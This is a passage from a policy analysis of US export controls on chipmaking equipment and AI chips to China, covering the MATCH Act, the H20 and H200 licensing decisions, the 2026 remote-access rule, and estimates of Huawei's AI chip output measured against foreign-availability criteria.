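ASML's immersion machines would not have to go through this test. The House text covered all DUV immersion lithography machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", where overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one chip layer with the next. Existing Dutch rules reached only some DUV machines, so the bill would cover older models that ASML could still sell. Without a performance limit, ASML also could not avoid the controls by designing a slightly weaker model for China, as Nvidia did with its chips.

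### How the bill changed in Congress

The House bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, soon offered a narrower version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Freifeld reported for Reuters that it dropped many of the original restrictions, including a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make. It still barred foreign companies from selling to certain Chinese chipmakers, including the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

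The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without these machines and probably would not be able to for years. His claim is reasonable for advanced lithography but too broad overall, given the progress of Chinese etching tools.

Support for export limits grew in November after reports linked Jensen Huang of Nvidia to a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was forming to limit exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding chip measures to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense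 Bill* (2026).

Scott's approval was the last that the MATCH Act needed to join the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Negotiators had softened the rules on servicing, so ASML and other companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. The 150-day period for allies remained. The MATCH Act was not yet law as of December 4, but its chances were good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

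### The objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that such measures were "unacceptable between partners" (quoted in Stanciuc). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

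The Netherlands also has a large commercial interest. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in ASML sales were at risk before negotiators softened the servicing rules. The legal objection may still be sincere, since a government can care about both its authority and its largest technology company.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. His forecast depends on how much the new limits would add to China's existing drive for self-reliance. The limits would give China more reason to make its own tools, but the House text partly addressed this by treating Chinese toolmakers as restricted buyers, which would deny them American and allied parts they need.

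Others doubt that restrictions on servicing would work. ChinaTalk doubts some experts' prediction that Chinese factories' foreign tools would stop working within a year without ASML and Tokyo Electron. Many of the engineers who service the tools are Chinese and would stay if the companies left. Parts would be harder to replace. Lithography machines need new lasers from time to time, and it was unclear whether the bill would stop the two usual suppliers, Cymer and Gigaphoton, from delivering them. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to provide substitutes.

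### Joint controls as an alternative to decontrol

If a claim of foreign availability is true, the control is not working, but lifting it is only one way to respond. If the other supplier is in an allied country, the ally can adopt the same control, leaving the buyer with no other supplier. Part 768 already requires a President who overrides a finding of foreign availability to negotiate with the supplying countries. The MATCH Act would go further by setting a deadline for allies and a penalty for missing it.

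Decontrol lets Lam make the sale. A joint control stops Tokyo Electron from making it too, which makes the American control more effective but brings Lam no revenue. Companies that complain about unfair competition therefore may not welcome a joint control. The countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, for example, would have applied to Lam as well as its Japanese competitor.

Joint controls also take time. Dutch and Japanese rules followed the American ones by about nine months or more, and the difference in servicing remained in 2026. Buyers can stockpile in the meantime. Both versions of the MATCH Act required officials who extended the deadline to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

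The United States can threaten ASML because ASML's machines contain American technology, but using that threat has drawbacks. Under the House text, US jurisdiction would cover foreign products with any controlled American content. On paper, this could defeat most claims of foreign availability, since Part 768 counts a supplier as non-US only if it is outside US jurisdiction. But this would not stop a shipment if the Dutch government told ASML to ignore the American rule. The rule would also give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to replace their American parts, which would weaken the threat in the future.

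The United States has lost this kind of dispute before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. Western European governments told companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different because it follows years of negotiation, and because chip tools matter to the allies' economies but not to their security. Those are good reasons to expect less resistance, but a Dutch government may still refuse to accept American control over its most valuable technology company.

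Putting the controls in a statute creates another risk. *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, in Tom's Hardware, describes how the bill would take many of these decisions away from the Commerce Department. This would reassure allies who had given up their own sales that a President could not then trade the controls away in a deal with China. But if China began making comparable immersion machines, BIS could not respond as it did for etching tools in 2015. The House text listed immersion machines by name, so Congress would have to amend the law or wait for it to expire.

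A joint control works best when there are few suppliers and all of them are in allied countries, as with advanced lithography. A joint control on desktop computers would have been much harder in 1989 because they had many suppliers. A joint control cannot work if the target country makes enough of the product itself.

If Tokyo Electron left China, Chinese companies could probably make substitutes for its etching tools, although these might be slower and the companies would struggle to replace every machine quickly. China has no comparable substitute for ASML's best machines. ChinaTalk suggests that if those stopped working, advanced chipmaking in China might not recover for some years, which would also limit how many AI chips Huawei could offer in place of Nvidia's.

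## AI chip decisions of 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and January 2026, the US government changed its policy on AI chips six times without publishing a finding about foreign supply. Before BIS relaxed its control on etching tools in 2015, its officials visited a Chinese toolmaker and the agency published such a finding. Nvidia and White House officials often cited competition from Huawei as a reason to allow sales, but they did so in interviews, on earnings calls and in private discussions, where nobody had to test the claim.

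### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure in the chip rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Like the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s, TPP measures the theoretical peak performance of hardware and does not account for software.

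TPP also leaves out how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and how fast it reads from its own memory (memory bandwidth). Training a large model depends heavily on arithmetic speed and the links between chips. Running a trained model often depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer.

Nvidia used these differences to design chips for China. The October 2022 rule required a license only for chips that reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without one by slowing its link. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link speed test. It also set lower TPP limits for chips with a high "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area), so that buyers could not combine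 many small, powerful chips.

To avoid the new limits, a chip like the H20 had to stay below a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3.2. Nvidia gave it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It had only 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory, which made it poor for training models but good for running them.

These figures come from the manufacturers' specifications:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Treatment of sales to China |
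|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | About 2,000 | License required since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | License required since October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | License required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

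### The global licensing rule of January 2025

On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion rule, which extended export licensing requirements for chips to the whole world. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips with few limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Most other countries could each receive chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and more if buyers accepted security conditions.

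Nvidia attacked the rule two days before it came out. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, wrote that the rule would control technology already widely available in gaming computers and consumer hardware. He was arguing that the technology was too widespread to control, since much of that hardware contained Nvidia's own chips and he named no foreign product that could replace them. In February Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China for AI infrastructure. This forecast depended on China having enough chips to export.

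The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule before companies had to comply. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that on May 13 BIS told its staff not to enforce requirements due to take effect two days later. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither reason depended on a finding about Huawei. Allies' complaints probably mattered, because the rule restricted many friendly governments that had done nothing to help China get chips.

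The same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the required license. The government was therefore trying to limit use of the main foreign alternative while American companies cited it as a reason to loosen the rules.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which TPP measures. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell.

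Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, responded by telling investors in May that US policy assumed China could not make AI chips, an assumption he called "clearly wrong". A week earlier, he had said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang was right that China could make AI chips, but the legal test depends on how good the chips are and how many there are. The fall in market share doesn't establish that Chinese chips were as good as Nvidia's, because for most of those years the United States had barred Nvidia from selling its best products in China, so Chinese companies could win sales without matching them.

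On July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to approve H20 licenses. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the sales would deny Huawei a huge market that it could use to grow and compete abroad. His argument was a forecast of Huawei's growth, and it would be a reason to sell the H20 even if Huawei's chips were much worse.

A formal foreign availability claim about the H20 would have had some merit on quality, because the H20 was so limited. Huawei's Ascend 910C had several times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), though the H20 had faster memory.

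Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave different reasons. He said the administration wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology and had made the H20 part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. The trade deal explains the timing better than the argument about Huawei does. Huawei's chips had changed little since April, whereas China had restricted magnet exports and the two governments had negotiated in Geneva and London. That argument may still have helped by making the concession easier to defend. The government issued the licenses in August, after Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue.

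### The H200 decision

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 and can train large models well. Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

This decision came closest to relying on foreign availability in the legal sense. Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the deliberations, that Trump had concluded the sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Officials also expected Huawei to make those systems in large numbers. If the report is accurate, the White House considered both quality and quantity, but it did not publish its performance comparison or its production estimate.

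The comparison was also between systems, whereas the export control applies to chips. Huawei can match the computing power of an Nvidia system by connecting many more of its own chips and using more electricity. A buyer may find that good enough, especially in China, where power is plentiful. But each large Huawei system uses more of a limited supply of chips, so the number of chips available matters more when Huawei competes this way.

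Other considerations also favored the decision. It followed a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping at the end of October and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The government would take 25% of the proceeds.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The TPP limit is just above the rating of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200. As with the computer thresholds of 1999 and 2000, officials seem to have chosen which products to allow and then set the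 limits to fit them.

The conditions were stricter than those for the H20:

- The chip had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of the shipments to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples before the chips left the United States.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.
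- The applicant had to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The first two conditions made it much harder for Nvidia to sell chips designed only for China, as it had with the A800, H800 and H20. A new chip of this kind would not qualify, however low its TPP, because it was not on the American market in January 2026. Its allowed volume would also be zero, because volume was capped at half of American sales.

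The case-by-case policy covered only exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly to China from another country still faced a presumption of denial. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States first, where the laboratory could test them and the government could collect a 25% tariff.

BIS said in the rule that it wanted to preserve American technological superiority and leadership in AI. It did not mention Huawei or any other foreign supplier in this explanation, and it discussed supply only in terms of preventing shortages for American customers. The rule therefore did not show whether BIS agreed with the White House's reported view of Huawei.

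### Why no formal assessment was required

Part 768 did not require an assessment before any of these decisions, because the AI chip controls were imposed for regional stability reasons and the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the procedure only to items "controlled for national security purposes".

BIS has classified its AI chip controls as regional stability controls since the first chip rule. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, lists the October 2022 requirements for China as new regional stability controls. The worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion rule was also for regional stability, and BIS wrote the January 2026 policy into the regional stability section of the regulations. Some AI servers also fall under encryption entries, which can carry national security controls, but Part 768 excludes encryption items that came from the munitions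 list.

The label probably matters more than the word "purposes". Elsewhere, Part 768 refers to "national security export controls", a separate category in the regulations, and a positive finding removes only those controls. A company could argue that "purposes" should matter more, because BIS regularly says that the chip rules protect national security, including in the 2023 rule. But the company would struggle to get a court to decide, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review.

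BIS may have had an ordinary reason for basing the chip controls on regional stability. National security controls usually follow lists agreed with other governments, as the etching control did. The United States imposed the chip controls on its own, and Russia could have blocked an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. But the choice means the formal test does not apply to the unilateral controls for which foreign competition is most likely to matter.

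The chip rules have their own small foreign availability provision. The section on exports for supercomputers, advanced chip production and chipmaking equipment calls for case-by-case review when a foreign-made item performs the same function as the American one and does not need a license under that section. This test is easier to meet than the one in Part 768 because an exporter does not have to show that the foreign item is as good or that there is enough of it. But an exporter who meets it gets only a less strict review, with no deadline, no published finding and no right to a license.

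BIS could have carried out a voluntary study with the same criteria. Nvidia's argument might have been strong on quantity, because for a country like China that criterion covers only military needs. Huawei could probably meet those needs long before it could supply every Chinese company that wants to train or run large models. That result would have exposed a weakness in the old test, since the chip controls are also meant to limit civilian AI developers.

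### China's restrictions on purchases

Nvidia needed China's cooperation as well as American permission to sell its chips there. At the end of July 2025, two weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Colette Kress, its finance chief, blamed politics and growing competition in China.

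The H200 also sold slowly at first. Sacks said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. By late February 2026 Nvidia had sold none there, and in May Huang said it had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

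Sales then rose for a few months. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. But on November 17 Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said without explanation that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s and had no plans to resume. Around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

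The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. If those chips accounted for all $2.4 billion, they would have cost $4,000 each, while an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the estimate was too high. If the chips are in Hong Kong, they have already reached China under US export law, which treats Hong Kong as part of the country. Beijing's import policy would then be the main barrier keeping them out of mainland data centers.

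American officials had approved far more chips than China took. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. That was close to the one million chips the Institute for Progress had estimated the January rule could allow. The approvals covered sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

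The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's summary in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). If so, case-by-case review gave the other departments less influence than the phrase suggests. In the 1980s, by contrast, Commerce often waited months or years for Defense to agree.

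Nvidia's poor sales are weak evidence that Huawei's chips were a good substitute, because the Chinese government limited what companies could import while their need for computing power was growing. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that many of these companies still wanted American products, although applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell.

Beijing's refusal of so many H200s is a sign that China has some domestic supply, because it probably couldn't do without them if its own chipmakers produced nothing useful. The refusal does not show that this supply is sufficient, since Beijing may accept a shortage for some years to build up those chipmakers.

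Beijing's restrictions also weaken Sacks's argument for selling. He expected American sales to take customers from Huawei, but Beijing could reserve those customers for Huawei even if Washington allowed the sales. American export licenses can keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia only if the Chinese government lets them buy its chips.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips they could not buy, such as the B200, by renting time on machines in other countries, such as Malaysia. This was generally legal. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

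*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19, restricts remote rentals of advanced chips by regulating the chips in the data center. Suppliers need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

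"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, summed across chips. About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach that level, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those that train the largest models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule combines the totals of data centers that work together as one system, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. An operator also needs a license if it starts serving a large Chinese customer years after buying the chips. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

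A second requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports. The rule also tightens the checks that foreign chip factories and packaging companies must make, to make it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it.

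The new rule is narrower than the AI Diffusion rule because it sets no general limit on how many chips a friendly country can buy. But it again makes American controls depend on what happens in data centers around the world. It is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning Bloomberg reported in December 2025. If Huawei's systems were comparable and plentiful, Chinese companies would lose little when they could no longer rent American ones. The two policies are more consistent if officials thought Huawei could match the H200 but not the newer chips in many overseas data centers.

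Leakage had been an argument for giving up controls on computers in the 1990s, but this time the government responded to it by extending the controls. The policy could still lead operators in Southeast Asia to buy Huawei's chips to serve Chinese customers, but only if Huawei has enough to export.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had "never seen" that happen with a BIS rule. This suggests that the White House did not want to leave the matter to BIS, which was then under scrutiny for its H200 approvals.

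The rule took effect without prior public comment. Companies can submit objections, including any evidence about foreign suppliers, until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already provided Chinese companies with more computing power than the rule allows have until February 17 to obtain a license.

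## Does Huawei's supply bear out the claim?

In 2025 Nvidia gave the Trump administration a report on Huawei to support its case for selling AI chips to China. According to The Wire China, whose reporter read the document, Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. Nvidia said Huawei's stockpile and the growing capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand".

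Nvidia did not say when Huawei would be able to do this or how Huawei's chips compared with its own. It did no new modeling and relied on outside estimates from CSIS, the research firm SemiAnalysis, and financial firms such as Bernstein and Morgan Stanley.

### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced chips that year, a fifth of Nvidia's figure for Huawei alone. Independent estimates are closer to Nvidia's. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected Huawei to ship 805,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared several analysts' figures and estimated 800,000.

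Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Many of Huawei's chips at the time contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. If the narrower count explains the difference, Lutnick's number was a reasonable estimate of what China could supply by itself, but it understated what Chinese buyers could get.

By December 2025 other officials' estimates of Huawei's output were much higher than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, summarizing a Bloomberg report, says US officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000, which equals a year's output at the 50,000 a month that Nvidia's own report projected SMIC would reach.

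In the newest detailed estimate, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which 430,000 will be 910Cs. The officials were therefore right to expect growth, but their forecast for the 910C was far too high.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's report | 200,000 to 450,000 | 1 million | No total given |
| Lutnick (all Chinese makers) | No figure | 200,000 | No figure |
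| US officials, December 2025 | No figure | No figure | "A few million" 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign memory |
| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Some published figures for Huawei's supply count dies, while others count chips. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the 910C contains two. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 910Cs. Nvidia's report cited a stockpile of 2 to 3 million AI chips that TSMC had made for Huawei. Patel and colleagues describe what seems to be the same stockpile as 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Nvidia may therefore have roughly doubled the stockpile by counting dies as finished chips.

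Estimates for the whole Chinese industry also depend on which chips they include. DIGITIMES (2026) forecast in April that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* put their 2025 deliveries at 1.65 million, probably because that count includes less powerful chips.

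### From chip counts to computing power

Chip counts make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is, because its chips are weaker. Analysts correct for this by converting each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total processing performance (TPP). The conversion for Huawei's 2026 output works like this:

1. Find each chip's TPP. The Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8,000. The 910C performs about 800 trillion on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 12,800.
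2. Divide by the H100's TPP of about 15,800. An Ascend 950 equals 0.51 of an H100, and a 910C equals 0.81.
3. Multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million Ascend 950s, equal to about 540,000 H100s, and 430,000 910Cs, equal to about 350,000.
4. Add the results. Huawei's output is equal to about 890,000 H100s.

Epoch AI, using slightly different ratings, estimates Huawei's output as equal to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. On these figures, Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4% as much computing power.

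Other comparisons give similar results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei made 800,000 910Cs in 2025, twice the number he thought likely, and that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips, mostly Blackwells. Huawei's chips would then have had 5.3% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Nvidia's own figure of 1 million Huawei chips would raise this only to 6.6%, even if all of them were 910Cs.

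Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told The Wire China that the United States would produce the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs in 2025 and 2026. The stockpile Nvidia had cited was at most 5% of that. According to Epoch AI figures in the same article, Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3% after adjusting for performance.

McGuire helped design the US chip controls, so he has a reason to want them to look effective. But Nvidia's numbers give almost the same result as his. Huawei could not have met global demand under any of these estimates.

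The number of American chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy is a better guide to whether Huawei can supply China than Nvidia's worldwide output is. If the 879,000 chips that the US government had approved for sale to China were all H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, they would provide about as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD applied to sell would provide nearly four times as much.

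These figures use theoretical peak performance. Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice, because its CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. But Huawei lags less in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running a trained model. Epoch AI projects that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's 2028 output would equal about 1% of Nvidia's by processing performance but 3.2% by memory bandwidth.

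### What limits Huawei's output

SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its densest chips, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment. This slows production and adds chances for defects. The share of working dies, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger.

In a simple model, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. If a wafer averages one such defect per 665 square millimeters, the approximate size of each die in the 910C, about 37% of those dies would work. At the same defect rate, 55% of the 400-square-millimeter dies in the Ascend 950 would work. Huawei probably chose the smaller dies for this reason, although they made the new chip less powerful than the 910C.

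Analysts disagree about how well SMIC is doing. In December 2025, McGuire took the weaker design as a sign that SMIC was struggling, and thought TSMC might have made most or all of the dies in earlier Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have more than enough capacity by the end of 2025. Both may be partly right, since SMIC could produce enough dies at a low yield and a high cost.

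The dies from Taiwan kept Huawei supplied while SMIC expanded. TSMC made Huawei's early AI chips openly until US restrictions stopped it in 2020. In 2023 and 2024, Huawei obtained nearly 3 million more dies through an intermediary, in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by mid-2026, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up the rest during the year.

Memory has been the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but companies had until December 31 to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

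China's requests in the 2025 trade talks support the view that memory was the bottleneck. Chinese officials, who presumably knew what their chipmakers lacked, asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies China could produce. The US officials may have reached their forecast of a few million by counting dies and overlooking memory, but they did not publish their method.

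Huawei has partly worked around the HBM shortage. Patel and colleagues had expected it to make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's higher total includes 750,000 units of a version called the 950PR, which probably uses a slower type of memory that China can make in volume. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei designed it for the stage of running a model that processes the user's input, which depends less on bandwidth than generating the answer does.

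Supply was still short late in the year. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that it could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). In November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with HBM under its own brand but did not name the manufacturer.

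The shortage may ease later in the decade. Epoch AI estimates that if China expands its memory production very quickly, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. Huawei could therefore supply China with a great deal of computing power even if it remains far behind Nvidia.

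### Applying the four criteria

The formal test in Part 768 does not cover the AI chip controls, but its criteria are still useful for judging Nvidia's claim.

Huawei's chips are clearly available in fact, since Chinese companies buy them in large numbers. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, June 2026) reported that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market.

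It is less certain whether Huawei's chips come from a non-US source. Huawei would probably qualify on location alone, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also asks claimants in its regulations how far the product relies on US technology. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei got many of these parts by stockpiling them before controls took effect or by evading the controls.

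In the estimate for 2026, chips that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM provide about 44% of Huawei's computing power. Huawei cannot count on getting more of that memory, so an assessment that treated all of this computing power as lasting Chinese supply would overstate what Huawei can sell in 2027.

To be of comparable quality, a foreign item must first have the characteristics that the control list specifies. The 910C and Ascend 950 meet this requirement, since both are well above the TPP of 4,800 at which the controls apply. Whether they are also comparable in performance and the other factors depends on which American chip they are compared with.

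| American chip | How Huawei's chips compare | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | The 910C has over five times the TPP but about 20% less memory bandwidth | Yes for training, arguably for running models |
| H200 | The 910C has 81% of the TPP and two-thirds of the bandwidth | Close on paper, weaker in use |
| B300 (Blackwell) | On 4-bit numbers, the B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 | No |

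The claim is hardest to support for the H200. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, which has slower memory than the H200. Software was also a serious problem. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete the training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. However, a 1,000-chip Ascend system trained a later model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, according to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*.

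The answer for the H200 may soon change. In December 2025 McGuire wrote that Huawei would not have a chip more powerful than the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reported that Huawei has since moved the first version to the first quarter of 2027. If Huawei meets that date, an exporter could make a good case that a Chinese chip matches the H200, but would still have to show that Huawei can make enough of the chips.

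### The problem with sufficient quantity

Under Part 768, foreign supply is sufficient for China if it meets the country's military needs. If the Chinese armed forces needed 100,000 AI chips a year, Huawei could meet that need with a fifteenth of its 2026 output. That would satisfy the legal criterion even if Chinese AI companies could not get the millions of chips they want.

Those companies can keep finding uses for more chips. McGuire calculated that if four Chinese companies shared 3 million H200s, each could build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating at the end of 2025.

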